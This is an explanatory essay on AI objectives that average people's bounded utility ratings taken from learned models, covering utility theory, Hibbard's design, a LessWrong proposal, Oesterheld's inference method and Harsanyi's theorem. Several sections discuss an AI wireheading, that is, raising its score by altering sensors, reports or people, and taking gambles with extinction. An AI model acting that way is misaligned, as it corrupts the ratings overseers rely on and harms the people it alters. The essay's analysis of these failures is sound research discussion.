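# Averaging many people's bounded utilities, taken from learned models of them, as an AI's objective

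## The objective and the ideas it rests on

The average bounded utility objective is a proposal for what an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should try to bring about. The AI learns a model of each person that predicts what that person would say or choose. Before acting, it predicts the futures each available action might lead to and uses every person's model to rate them on a fixed scale, usually from 0 to 1. It averages the ratings and takes the action with the highest expected average. *Brief Question about FAI approaches*, a post by Dolores on the web forum LessWrong, proposed a version of this as a route to "friendly AI" (FAI). Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) developed a related design mathematically.

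The appeal is that nobody has to write down what is good for human beings. The AI only has to predict people well enough to ask them. In symbols, it chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x) \;\middle|\; a\right], \qquad 0 \le u_i(x) \le 1$$

where *a* is an action, *x* is the future that follows, *n* is the number of people and *u*ᵢ(*x*) is person *i*'s rating of that future. The symbol 𝔼 stands for expected value: the average over all the futures that might follow, each weighted by its probability. Suppose there are three people, and one action leads for certain to a future that they rate 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5. Its score is 0.6. A riskier action has an even chance of a future with average rating 0.9 and one with average rating 0.2, so it scores 0.55, and the AI takes the safe one.

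The arithmetic is trivial. The hard part is what the ratings mean, and whether one person's 0.6 belongs in the same sum as another's.

### Utility functions and their freedom of scale

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, in such a way that a person prefers whichever choice has the higher expected number. It is not obvious that anyone has such a function. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when someone does. Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each, and it needs four assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives in this form:

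- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both A and B does not change which of them the person prefers.

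Anyone whose preferences meet all four behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

Continuity also gives a way to measure utility. Suppose Ann prefers a job abroad to her present job, and her present job to unemployment. We can assign the job abroad a utility of 1 and unemployment a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between keeping her present job and a gamble with a 70% chance of the job abroad and a 30% chance of unemployment, then her present job has utility 0.7. This number describes which risks she would take, but doesn't directly measure how strongly she feels.

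The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends was arbitrary, which makes averaging awkward. The theorem fixes a utility function only up to a "positive affine transformation", meaning that multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding the same constant to each gives a new function that describes the same preferences. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, is a transformation of this kind.

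For one person this does no harm. For two people it can decide the outcome. Suppose that a town in which only Ann and Ben live can build a swimming pool or a concert hall. Now double all of Ann's numbers and subtract 0.4:

| | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, original numbers | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Hall, original numbers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Pool, Ann rescaled | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
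| Hall, Ann rescaled | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

The pool wins on the original numbers and the hall wins on the new ones, even though Ann's preferences, including which gambles she would accept, have not changed. The doubling changes the result because it makes each of Ann's units count for twice as much against Ben's. The subtraction has no effect on the result because it takes the same amount from both options.

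Every number in the table lies between 0 and 1, but keeping ratings inside a range does not by itself determine how large each person's unit should be. Range normalisation gives each person's worst outcome 0 and their best 1, but that is an extra decision, which needs its own defence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not offer one. The economist John Quiggin (2002) notes in *Expected utility* that they denied that the numerical character of their utilities had any normative significance.

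How bad this is depends partly on what one thinks utility is. Some philosophers hold that a utility function measures something real, such as strength of desire. On that view, there may be a fact about whether Ann wants the hall more than Ben wants the pool, even if her choices do not reveal it. Others treat the function as a convenient summary of a preference ordering. If they are right, there is no such fact, and whoever builds the AI makes an ethical choice when they set the scales.

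### Bounded people, bounded totals and infinite values

"Bounded" in the objective's name applies to each person's rating. No rating can exceed 1, so nobody can add more than 1/*n* to the average, however much they stand to gain. The sum of the ratings can reach *n*, so its limit grows with the population, but dividing by *n* keeps the average between 0 and 1.

A different approach leaves each person's welfare uncapped and bounds the total. The LessWrong discussion *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* suggests adding up everyone's welfare, then applying a bounded increasing function such as arctan, which never rises above about 1.57. This can rank an option higher even though it gives everyone less expected welfare. Suppose two people can either get one unit of welfare each for certain or take a coin flip that gives both of them 2.2 units or both of them nothing. The flip gives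 each person more welfare in expectation, 1.1 against 1. But the safe option scores arctan(2), about 1.11, while the flip's expected score is half of arctan(4.4), about 0.67. The philosopher Petra Kosonen describes the general problem in the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University: such a rule recommends prospects that are better for none and worse for some. An average of individually bounded ratings avoids this problem. The expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, so anything that raises every person's expected rating also raises the objective.

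Capping only the value of extra people is not enough either. In *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a LessWrong post on bounded utility functions, a reader observes that such a cap would stop an AI from pursuing a promise of endless happy copies of one woman, Alice, but not a promise to make a single copy and give her an enormous amount of utility.

An infinite utility value belongs to a particular outcome, whereas an unbounded utility function has no upper limit and may still give every outcome a finite value. In Pascal's Wager, heaven is infinitely good, so even the slightest chance of it outweighs any finite loss. An agent that values a world by the number of paper clips in it has an unbounded utility function, but it gives a finite value to every world with a finite number of paper clips. A utility function can also have a maximum that is infinite. In *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*,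 the computer scientist Daniel Lehmann considers a patient with a few weeks to live who can have an operation that leads either to a long and happy life or to immediate death. If the patient would accept the operation at any probability of success above zero, then the long life is infinitely better than the remaining weeks, and it may also be the best possible outcome. This preference violates continuity and cannot be expressed by ratings between 0 and 1, though Lehmann argues that violating continuity does not make the patient irrational.

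### Why anyone wanted a bound

Within this proposal, the usual reason for bounding utilities is to guard against a utility monster, a being whose gains count for so much that the sum of utilities is highest when it gets everything. An older reason is that, without a bound, expected utility can break down even for a single agent.

The classic case is the St Petersburg gamble, which Nicolaus Bernoulli raised in 1713. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player 2ⁿ dollars if that takes *n* flips. The player has a 1/2 chance of 2 dollars, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possibilities adds one dollar to the expected payment, so the expected payment is infinite. Someone who maximises expected money should therefore give up everything they own to play, even though they have a 3/4 chance of winning no more than 4 dollars.

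Gabriel Cramer answered in 1728 that a sensible person gets no more use out of twenty million coins than out of ten million. Capping the value of the prizes in this way makes the gamble's expected value finite. If no prize is worth more than 2ᵐ, the first *m* possibilities contribute 1 each and all the rest together contribute 1, for a total of *m* + 1. A cap of about a million (2²⁰) makes the gamble worth 21. Daniel Bernoulli's better-known answer of 1738 used the logarithm of wealth, which flattens without reaching a ceiling. This gives a finite expected utility when the prizes are the original dollar amounts. But Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that one can enlarge the prizes to make up for the flattening, so that the player wins 2ⁿ units of utility and the expected utility is infinite again. A ceiling on utility solves this version too, but ruling out infinite outcomes does not, because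 every prize is still finite, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* stresses.

Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson observed that any nonzero probability that the offer is genuine makes its expected utility infinite. Doubting that a casino could pay therefore doesn't avoid the problem unless the agent gives a genuine offer a probability of exactly zero, which is hard for an agent that keeps an open mind about how the world works.

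The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, turned that worry into a theorem. He represents an agent's environment as an unknown function from inputs to outputs. The agent has tried finitely many inputs, and it gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen. These probabilities need not be computable, but they must stay above some positive computable lower limit. De Blanc proved that, for a computable utility function, the expected utility of any untried input converges if the function is bounded and is undefined if it is unbounded.

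The proof rests on how fast the outputs of computer programs can grow. The largest output among the first n programs, a relative of the "Busy Beaver" numbers, exceeds every computable function of n infinitely often. The agent's probabilities cannot shrink as fast, because they have a computable lower limit. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have payoffs so large that, even after weighting by probability, each contributes at least 1 in absolute value to the sum, so the sum does not converge. This is worse than the St Petersburg paradox, in which one odd gamble has infinite expected value, because the agent has no usable expectation for anything it has not already tried.

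Two years later, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly. De Blanc listed four ways to avoid the problem: use a utility function that depends on something other than the agent's perceptions, use an uncomputable one, consider a smaller set of hypotheses, or bound the utility function, which he thought might be the simplest. Another remedy is to ignore very small probabilities, and the naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777 to neglect any below one in 10,000. But each possible order of a shuffled pack of cards is far less likely than that, so this rule would neglect all of them even though one must occur.

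These results do not prove that the 0-to-1 scale is the right one, because any utility function over finitely many outcomes is already bounded, and Hibbard avoids the infinities by restricting his definitions to finite sets.

A participant in the thread under Dolores's post imagined someone whose utility is the number of kittens that exist, so that one kitten for certain is exactly as good as a one-in-a-million chance of a million kittens. If there can be at most *M* kittens, dividing by *M* puts this person's utility between 0 and 1, with each kitten worth 1/*M*. The sums now converge, but the person is just as willing to take long shots as before. To remove that willingness, the utility curve has to flatten as the number of kittens grows. Rescaling can't do this, because flattening the curve changes what the person wants.

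There is some reason to think that real preferences level off. Robert Aumann argued, in Lehmann's summary, that a person with unbounded utility would give up a long and happy life for an arbitrarily small chance of some sufficiently wonderful prize, with death as the alternative, which hardly anyone would do. It is much harder to say where the upper limit lies. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* pointed out that a limit low enough to matter in practice looks like indifference to how many lives are at stake, while an astronomically high one makes no practical difference.

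### Satisfaction and preference

The formula can use answers to either of two different questions, "How satisfied are you with your life?" or "Which of these two futures would you rather see happen?" Dolores had the first in mind. The AI would ask the model of a person, living in the predicted future, how satisfied it was compared with the average. Another participant objected that a utility function encodes preferences, not how happy someone is. Dolores replied that one could still build a machine to maximise reported satisfaction, and that "utility" was just shorthand.

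Treating utility as reported satisfaction leaves out some things people care about. A mother may care that her children do well after she dies, but her reports of her own satisfaction can't reflect whether they do. De Blanc makes a similar point about his own formalism, in which utility depends only on perceptions. He compares this to assuming that a person cares about perceiving family and friends and not about the family and friends themselves. Satisfaction scores also aren't defined by preferences between gambles, as utilities are. Someone who rates their satisfaction at 0.7 may not consider their life as good as a 70% chance of a perfect life and a 30% chance of the worst one.

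The two questions also tend to go to different versions of a person. A satisfaction question goes to the future person, whom the AI may have made easier to please. A preference question can go to the model of the person as they are now, which gives a present-self rating. The AI can't raise that rating by making the future person easier to please, but the rating relies on someone who may know very little about the life they are judging.

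### Five difficulties

Wireheading is the danger that the AI raises the measured average by altering sensors, reports or people, without bringing about what the ratings were meant to measure. Capping utilities may still leave a milder form of the utility monster problem, since a person whose ratings range from 0 to 1 across the available options has more influence than one whose ratings barely change. Someone whose preferences are inconsistent, in that they violate the four axioms, has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for a model to represent. Comparing utility between people requires a common unit, which their separate choices do not provide. A model's answer to a question may depend on the wording or on the model's errors as well as on what the person wants.

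The evidence on these difficulties comes from the detailed designs, theorems, thought experiments, formal models of agents, studies of people, experiments on language models that stand in for people, and systems that already combine many people's learned preferences. These sources differ so much that it makes most sense to take them one at a time.

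## Two designs written out in detail

Hibbard starts from the claim that people cannot write down what they value. He cites an experiment, taken from Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm's survey of the psychology literature, in which researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which face they preferred. The researchers then laid the photographs face down and handed over the chosen one or, sometimes, secretly, the other. Many of the men happily explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

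If people know their own values this poorly, any rules they write for an AI will contain mistakes. Hibbard wants an AI to learn human values statistically instead, as translation software learns language. He argues that programs that learn from large samples of real language translate better than programs that follow linguists' rules. But only a powerful AI could learn human values this way, and a powerful AI isn't safe until it has learned them. Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) proposes to solve this problem by dividing the work between an agent that only observes and an agent that acts. His book develops the same design.

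### The observing agent

The observing agent looks for the computer program that best explains everything it has recorded, including what people say and do. That program then serves as a model of the world and of everyone in it. The agent picks

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} \; P(h \mid q)\; 4^{-|q|}$$

where *h* is the record, *q* is a candidate program, *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that the program would produce that record, and |*q*| is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit divides a program's score by four, so a long program has to predict the record much better than a short one to win.

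Suppose the record consists of 100 tosses of a fair coin. A 20-bit program that generates random tosses produces that exact sequence with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so it scores 2⁻¹⁴⁰. A 120-bit program that lists the tosses is certain to reproduce them, but its length lowers its score to 2⁻²⁴⁰. The agent picks the short program, which describes the coin correctly.

Hibbard proves that this search always ends. There is always a program that lists the whole record, and a longer program can't beat it, so the agent only has to check finitely many candidates. But the search is far from practical. Even in the coin example there are more than 10³⁶ programs of up to 120 bits, and a record of human society would be enormously longer.

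The record must also show how people respond to an AI, but for safety the observing agent must not act. Hibbard therefore adds many surrogate agents, each of which talks with one person. The surrogates don't communicate with one another, so none of them can build a model of society. The observing agent watches all their conversations.

Hibbard proves that the observing agent will report its model accurately and take no other action. A program's score depends only on the program and the record, which is complete before the agent reports, so a false report could not raise the score. The agent also makes no predictions about what people will do with its report, so it cannot slant the report to influence them.

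The proof does not cover the surrogates, which the 2012 paper simply describes as safe and of human-level ability. So the design needs many safe, human-level AIs before it can begin, and building even one is a large part of the original problem.

### Asking the models for a number

The acting agent takes over the finished world model and a list of the people alive at the time. To rate a possible future, it runs the model forward to that future and asks each modelled person, in ordinary language, to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1. For young children, it asks their modelled parents or guardians instead. Nobody has to work out how the model produces its answers, which Hibbard thinks is beyond human engineers.

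The model of a person is probabilistic, so the same question can lead to different answers. Equation 7.7 in Hibbard's book averages them. In simplified notation, it is

$$u_d = \frac{\sum_{z} P(z)\, w(z)}{\sum_{z} P(z)}$$

where *d* is the person, *z* is one way the conversation could go, *P*(*z*) is its probability and *w*(*z*) is the number the person gives at the end. The sums include only conversations in which the person answers within a time limit.

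Suppose the agent must decide whether to replace an island's ferry with a bridge. The island has three inhabitants, and the agent asks the model of one of them, Clara, about her life two years after the bridge opens:

| Clara's answer | Probability | Answer × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| No answer in time | 0.1 | Left out |

The last column adds up to 0.60. Dividing by 0.9, the probability that Clara answers, gives her rating of 0.67. If the other two islanders' ratings are 0.40 and 0.70, the average over people, which is equation 7.8, is 0.59. The agent gives this future a probability of 80%. In the remaining 20% of cases, storms keep closing the bridge, and the average rating is 0.30. The bridge's expected score is therefore 0.53. If keeping the ferry scores 0.52, the agent builds the bridge.

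The outcome here depends on how the formula treats a missing answer. If a missing answer counted as 0, Clara's rating would be 0.60, the bridge would score 0.51, and the ferry would stay. It isn't obvious which treatment is right, since Clara might fail to answer because she is confused or ill, or because she objects to the question.

In a full calculation, the agent scores each future time step, multiplies each score by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay, and adds up the results. A rating 50 steps ahead counts for about 0.5% as much as a rating now if γ is 0.9, and about 61% as much if γ is 0.99. Hibbard wants γ close to 1 so that the agent takes long-term consequences seriously.

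### Asking people as they are now

Hibbard points out that in this version the agent can raise its score by making people easier to please. If Clara loves the ferry, the agent could keep it, or it could build the bridge and alter Clara until she loves the bridge instead. Equations 7.9 to 7.13 instead rate outcomes using the model of Clara as she is today.

Today's Clara has never seen the island with a bridge, so the agent has to show it to her. It runs two copies of the world model, one set in the present and one in the future she is to judge. Clara's model stays in the present copy and explores a short stretch of time in the future copy. She chooses where to go and what to look at, and the agent sends her commands to the future copy and returns the pictures and sound. When she has seen enough, she gives a number. The agent averages over her possible answers as before (7.9).

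The remaining equations mostly deal with uncertainty. The record does not pin down exactly what state Clara is in today, so the agent averages her rating over the possible states (7.10). It then averages over people (7.11) and over the detailed states of the world that a given future record might conceal (7.12). Equation 7.13 specifies that the people it asks are those of the present. Put together, the score of a future record *h*′ is

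$$u(h') = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid h')\; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} u_d^{\text{now}}(z')$$

where *z*′ is a detailed state of the world that fits the record, *D* is the list of people, and the superscript marks a present-self rating. Whether present-self ratings are enough to prevent wireheading is a further question.

Ratings from present people go out of date. Hibbard asks whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the world today, so he has the acting agent relearn everyone's values at regular intervals. He writes these updates into the agent's definition because the agent would have no reason to choose them if it judged them by its current objective.

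Touring a future is also different from living in it, as Hibbard concedes. A short visit could show Clara that the bridge is quick and her neighbours look healthy, but not what it would be like to live for ten years without the daily company on the ferry. He expects people who tour a catastrophe to at least give it a low rating, which is plausible, but most decisions are between options much closer in value. The rating may also depend on how the software presents the future, which the equations don't specify.

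### One person, one vote

Hibbard writes that there is no rigorous basis for adding up different people's utilities, but he thinks the alternative is worse, because an AI that cannot combine people's values can serve only one person's. If that AI is powerful, it makes that person a dictator. To combine values fairly, he limits everyone's utilities to the same range, 0 to 1, which he compares to the democratic principle of "one person, one vote".

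Unlike ballots, though, these ratings don't all have the same weight. Hibbard notes that someone who gives every future the same number has no effect on the decision. Someone who rates the bridge 1 and the ferry 0 has ten times as much influence on the choice as someone who rates them 0.55 and 0.45, and the second person may simply be more cautious with numbers. A person who would exaggerate to get their way is also a problem, because an accurate model of them will reproduce the exaggeration.

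Averaging is also meant to smooth out inconsistencies in how people assign numbers. This works if the errors are independent. If each of 10,000 ratings is typically off by 0.2 in a random direction, the average will typically be off by only 0.002. But if the wording of the question leads everyone to rate one future 0.1 too high, the average will be 0.1 too high however many people the agent asks. Hibbard's final formula also gives extra weight to improvements for the least satisfied people.

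### What Hibbard concedes

Hibbard has a proof about the observing agent, but he says that he "cannot offer a proof" that the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour. Instead, he argues that every sane person would rate human extinction close to 0, so the average rating would also be close to 0. Since the agent acts to raise the average, he concludes that its unintended actions will not cause human extinction or anything else that a large majority of people abhor.

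This does not follow, even if the models are perfect, because the agent maximises an expected average. Suppose people rate the present at 0.5, and some project has a 90% chance of leading to a world they rate at 0.7 and a 10% chance of causing extinction, which they rate at 0. The project's expected score is 0.63, so the agent goes ahead, though many people would refuse that gamble. If their ratings were von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, anyone who refused would have to rate the present above 0.63. But the agent never asks people about risks, so nothing ensures that their ratings are utilities of this kind.

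The design also requires a detailed record of what everyone says and does. Hibbard calls it "intrusive and manipulative" and adds that any superhuman AI is likely to be the same. In the book he says it goes against his own somewhat libertarian instincts. He suggests a contract in which people agree to let the AI model them in exchange for having their values count. Presumably the values of anyone who refuses would not count.

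Hibbard also acknowledges a political risk. The design relies on humanity's collective judgement, and he points out that the Nazis came to power in a democracy and that slavery lasted in the United States for most of a century after its constitution established a democracy.

Finally, no physically possible computer could solve the equations exactly. Hibbard proposes sampling possible histories at random and breaking the world model into parts, such as a separate module for talking with each person. An agent built this way would act on estimates, and its estimates of people might be worst in unfamiliar futures, where the surrogates' conversations are least informative.

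### A satisfaction maximiser with a veto

The LessWrong proposal has a similar central idea but almost no mathematics. Dolores had been reading *So You Want to Save the World*, Muehlhauser's overview of the technical problems in making advanced AI safe, and doubted that anyone could extract one clean utility function from human values. Dolores instead suggested an "average bounded utility maximizer", which would average the models' answers over time as well as over people.

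Dolores wanted the models to give satisfaction scores in standard deviations above or below the average. A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average. These units have no upper limit, so the AI would need another rule to fit the scores into a fixed range. The choice of average matters even more. If people compare themselves with others living in the same future, their scores always average zero, however happy or miserable everyone is, so the AI has nothing to maximise. Comparing them with today's population would avoid this.

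One participant predicted that the AI would keep everyone in a protected vegetative state, responding to any stimulus by reporting the highest permitted happiness. Dolores answered that the proposal included a "reflexive consistency" criterion to prevent this. The AI uses the model of the person as they are now to predict whether they would reject their future self as somebody else. If they would, the AI replaces the future self's rating with 0.

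Another participant summarised the scheme, named their own version of it the "Bounded Approved Utility Maximizer", and asked for two clarifications. One was whether the bound applied to each person or to the total. Dolores said it applied to each person, and described it as an equal share of the machine's utility that people could divide among possible futures however they liked. This could mean that everyone rates futures on the same scale, or that everyone has the same fixed budget to divide among them. On a 0-to-1 scale, someone who loves two futures and hates a third can rate them 1, 1 and 0. With a budget of 1, they can only give them ½, ½ and 0, so they have less influence on each future they love than someone who loves only one. Dolores also spoke of normalising ratings to a universal range, which suggests a scale rather than a budget.

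The participant also asked whether a rejection rules a future out completely or only lowers its score. Suppose 999 people rate a future 0.9 and one person rejects it. If the rejection only counts as a rating of 0, the average is still about 0.90, so the AI will choose this future over a present that everyone rates 0.6. If a rejection rules the future out, one person can block a change that everyone else wants. Dolores had described rejections as ruling futures out, but said that the approval step needed more thought. A later refinement required all of a person's past selves, at some level of detail, to accept each new self.

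It is also unclear what the present self is supposed to judge. A participant argued that if people can reject a wireheaded future self because they don't want to become like that, then a racist can reject a future self who is no longer racist. Similarity of personality doesn't work as a test either, because anyone who lives for centuries should expect their personality to change. Dolores was willing to let the racist object, and preferred this to building the programmers' morality into the machine. The models might, however, have access to all the AI's factual knowledge, so that nobody would be racist through factual error alone. The participant replied that "valid continuation" of a person was a confused concept, and that the AI might as well ask the models about a nonsense word.

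This criticism is serious. One person may think the question is about shared memories, another about character, and another about whether they admire the future self. The AI would treat their answers as if they meant the same thing, and each rejection would lower a future's score by the same amount.

### The question in the black box

Another participant restated the proposal to isolate its weak point. A set of tests, T, turns each modelled person's situation into a number, and everything that matters depends on T. To avoid wireheading, for instance, T must give a low score to a future in which people are wireheading. The participant complained that the proposal treated T, the hard part, as a black box and concentrated on the bookkeeping around it.

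Dolores replied that treating people as black boxes was the point, since the AI only has to predict what they would say. The participant asked why the AI should only predict answers. If it runs a model of someone who rejects wireheading, it has access to the mechanism that produces the rejection and could apply it directly to possible futures. Dolores answered that a neural network can reproduce a system's behaviour without anyone being able to explain a particular output. It is easy to ask such a model a question but very hard to read someone's values out of it, and a better method could replace the questions later. Hibbard relies on questions for much the same reason.

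That is a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't help anyone choose the right one, and the choice can change what the AI does to people. The participant suggested that the proposal replaced "what's best for people?" with "what would people choose?". Dolores disagreed, because the AI would maximise reported life satisfaction. If someone wanted to try heroin, the AI would predict that the drug would lower their satisfaction by more than the annoyance of being stopped, and it would intervene. An AI with the same models that asked people which choice they preferred might not intervene.

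One participant in the thread also objected that people's values are still developing. People have something like a treasure map for finding morality, the participant wrote, and an AI that treats their present values as final would be like an AI built by the ancient Greeks that still had the Greeks' preconceptions. Hibbard's regular updates partly answer this objection because they let the AI follow people as they change their minds, but the AI would still act on their mistakes in the meantime.

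The models might also be people. A model that can explore a future, think about it and report how it feels may have experiences of its own, and a participant pointed out that such models would not have the best possible lives. Both designs would create vast numbers of them, and neither counts their welfare in the average.

### Inferring utilities instead of asking

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, infers what a being wants without asking it questions, using its physical form and what that form tends to bring about. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Formal versions usually start with a list of agents and their utility functions, but the physical world does not come with such a list.

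He therefore works with cellular automata, simple model worlds made of cells. Each cell is in one of a finite number of states, and a fixed rule determines the next state of the whole world from the present one. Some patterns of cells might amount to agents, but nothing labels them as such. To find out what a pattern wants, Oesterheld imagines that someone chose it in order to achieve a goal, and uses Bayes' theorem to work out which goal that was likely to be:

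$$P(u \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid u)\, P(u)}{P(s)}$$

Here *s* is a pattern at a particular time and *u* is a possible utility function. *P*(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with goal *u* would pick this pattern, so it is high when few other patterns would serve the goal as well as this one does. Almost anything increases entropy, for example, so a pattern that increases it gives little evidence that this is its goal. *P*(*u*) is higher for goals that take fewer symbols to describe. *P*(*s*) makes the probabilities of all the possible goals add up to 1.

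A thermostat shows how this works, with invented numbers and only three possible goals:

| Possible goal | *P*(*u*) | *P*(*s* given *u*) | Product | *P*(*u* given *s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the room at 20°C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.89 |
| Keep it at 20°C except on Tuesdays in March | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| No preference | 0.79 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.07 |

"No preference" was the most likely answer before we looked at the thermostat, but it is now very unlikely, because a device picked at random would hardly ever control the temperature this well. The strange goal about Tuesdays fits almost as well as the simple one but starts with a much lower probability.

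The pattern's welfare in a given history of the world is the average of the values that the possible utility functions assign to that history, weighted by these probabilities. Oesterheld adds up the welfare of every pattern at every time. A stone should come out as having no preference, so its utility function is constant and cannot affect any choice. This means he needs no list of people. He also doesn't need to ask anyone questions, so animals and babies can count, and there is no wording to get wrong.

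But the method has to assume that beings are roughly rational to infer what they want from what they do. A smoker who has tried to give up ten times, for example, will say that they want to stop if the AI asks. The method may still infer from their behaviour that they want to smoke, unless it also models addiction well.

Inference doesn't provide a common unit for comparing people either. Oesterheld sets the problem aside and hopes that determining everyone's utility function by the same procedure is fair enough. In a footnote, he recommends limiting utilities to a range such as 0 to 1, because this avoids infinite utilities and allows normalisation.

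Even with that range, his total is far from "one person, one vote". It adds up welfare at every time step, so someone who lives for eighty years is counted about twice as often as someone who lives for forty. It also covers every finite set of cells, so the formula as written counts both a brain and the same brain without one of its cells, although the two probably have almost the same preferences. The sum may also be infinite, or depend on the order of addition, although Oesterheld argues that one can often still compare two histories term by term.

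Oesterheld's later paper, *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-Being in Physicalist World Models* (2018), adapts the method to the view that happiness consists in believing that one's preferences are fulfilled. A mother who wrongly believes that her children are thriving does well on this measure but badly on the original one.

### What a design on paper can show

Writing a design out exactly makes some mistakes easier to find. In Hibbard's equation 7.7, the future person is both the one whose life is judged and the one judging it, which gives the agent a motive to change them. He could fix this by changing one of these roles. Dolores's proposal was in ordinary prose, and even whose utility the bound applied to was unclear until a reader asked questions.

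Oesterheld's formula is precise, but its result is hard to test. It requires complete information about the world down to its particles, a prior probability that no computer can calculate, and an agreed theory of rational choice. Oesterheld worries that huge numbers of trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and says this is hard to check because nobody can compute the total.

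All three authors also leave the most important quantities as symbols. Hibbard's *w*(*z*) is the number a modelled person gives, and the equations work equally well whether that number reflects a settled judgement or would have been different if the agent had asked a day later. Only experiments with real people and real models can show which. Whether it makes sense to add the numbers at all is a mathematical and ethical question, and economists had been proving theorems about it for decades before anyone proposed having an AI add them.

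## Theorems on adding up different people's utilities

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known of these theorems in 1955. He asked what a society's preferences must look like if they are rational and also respect the preferences of its members. For "society" we can read "the AI", since the AI also has to rank risky options on behalf of a group. In the version that Karni and Weymark (2024) give in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, the theorem has four premises:

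- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Society's preferences satisfy them too.
- If everyone likes one lottery at least as much as another, so does society. If, in addition, someone strictly prefers it, so does society. This is the Pareto condition.
- For each person, there is some pair of lotteries between which only that person has a preference.

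It follows that society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities:

$$W(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, u_i(p) + c, \qquad w_i > 0$$

Here *p* is a lottery, *W* is society's expected utility, *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s expected utility, *w*ᵢ is that person's weight, and *c* is a constant that does not affect choices.

A small example contains most of the proof. Suppose only Ann and Ben exist, and doing nothing has utility 0 for each of them and for society. Option A raises only Ann's utility, option B raises only Ben's, and option C raises both, in each case by 1. Let *a* and *b* be the values that society gives to A and B. Compare a coin flip between A and B with a coin flip between C and doing nothing. Either flip raises each person's expected utility by ½, so both people are indifferent between the flips, and by the Pareto condition society is too. Since society maximises expected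 utility, half of *a* plus half of *b* must equal half the value of C, so C is worth *a* + *b* to society.

An option that gives Ann 0.3 and Ben nothing is as good for both of them as a 30% chance of A, so society values it at 0.3*a*. The weights are positive because society must prefer A, which helps Ann and hurts nobody, to doing nothing. The general proof uses only the fact that mixing two lotteries mixes everyone's expected utilities, and society's, in the same proportions, so it doesn't need convenient options like A.

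The premises also rule out a social preference between the two coin flips, even though the flip between C and nothing always treats Ann and Ben alike and the flip between A and B always leaves one of them with nothing. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this kind of reasoning leaves out fairness. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, agree but accept the omission because they want to measure a society's overall loss, not how it is spread. That justification is weaker for an AI that acts on the sum instead of only measuring loss.

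The premises about rationality are also stronger than they look. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* points out that completeness makes all goods comparable, and that continuity implies no good is infinitely more valuable than another. Continuity therefore rules out the preferences of Lehmann's patient, for whom a long life was infinitely more valuable than another good.

If the premises hold, though, an AI that maximises the expected value of some quantity and always respects unanimous preferences behaves as if it had given each person a weight, even if its builders never thought about weights.

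Separate decision-makers also need to use the same weights, as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) argues. Suppose one AI counts Ann's utility double and another counts Ben's double. The first will take 1.5 units of utility from Ben to give Ann 1, and the second will take 1.5 from Ann to give Ben 1. Each action raises the acting AI's weighted total, but together they leave Ann and Ben each worse off by 0.5.

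### What the weights mean

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights on people's utilities. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, note that the weights can even depend on what people want. A planner could satisfy every premise of the theorem while giving almost no weight to someone with supposedly bad taste, or while giving extra weight to someone whose preferences are unlike everyone else's, to protect minorities.

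A weight also means nothing until we fix the scale it applies to. In the choice between the pool and the hall, halving Ann's weight would have cancelled the doubling of her numbers.

In 1976 the economist Amartya Sen made the deeper objection that the numbers in Harsanyi's sum may not measure how well off anybody is. John Weymark later formalised this objection. Suppose a person's well-being is the square of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so that someone at 0.7 on the utility scale has a well-being of 0.49. Squaring the expected utility of every lottery leaves the lotteries in the same order, so we cannot tell from the person's preferences which scale to add. The choice matters because the sum of utilities is then the sum of the square roots of people's well-being, and maximising that favours the badly off more than maximising total well-being would.

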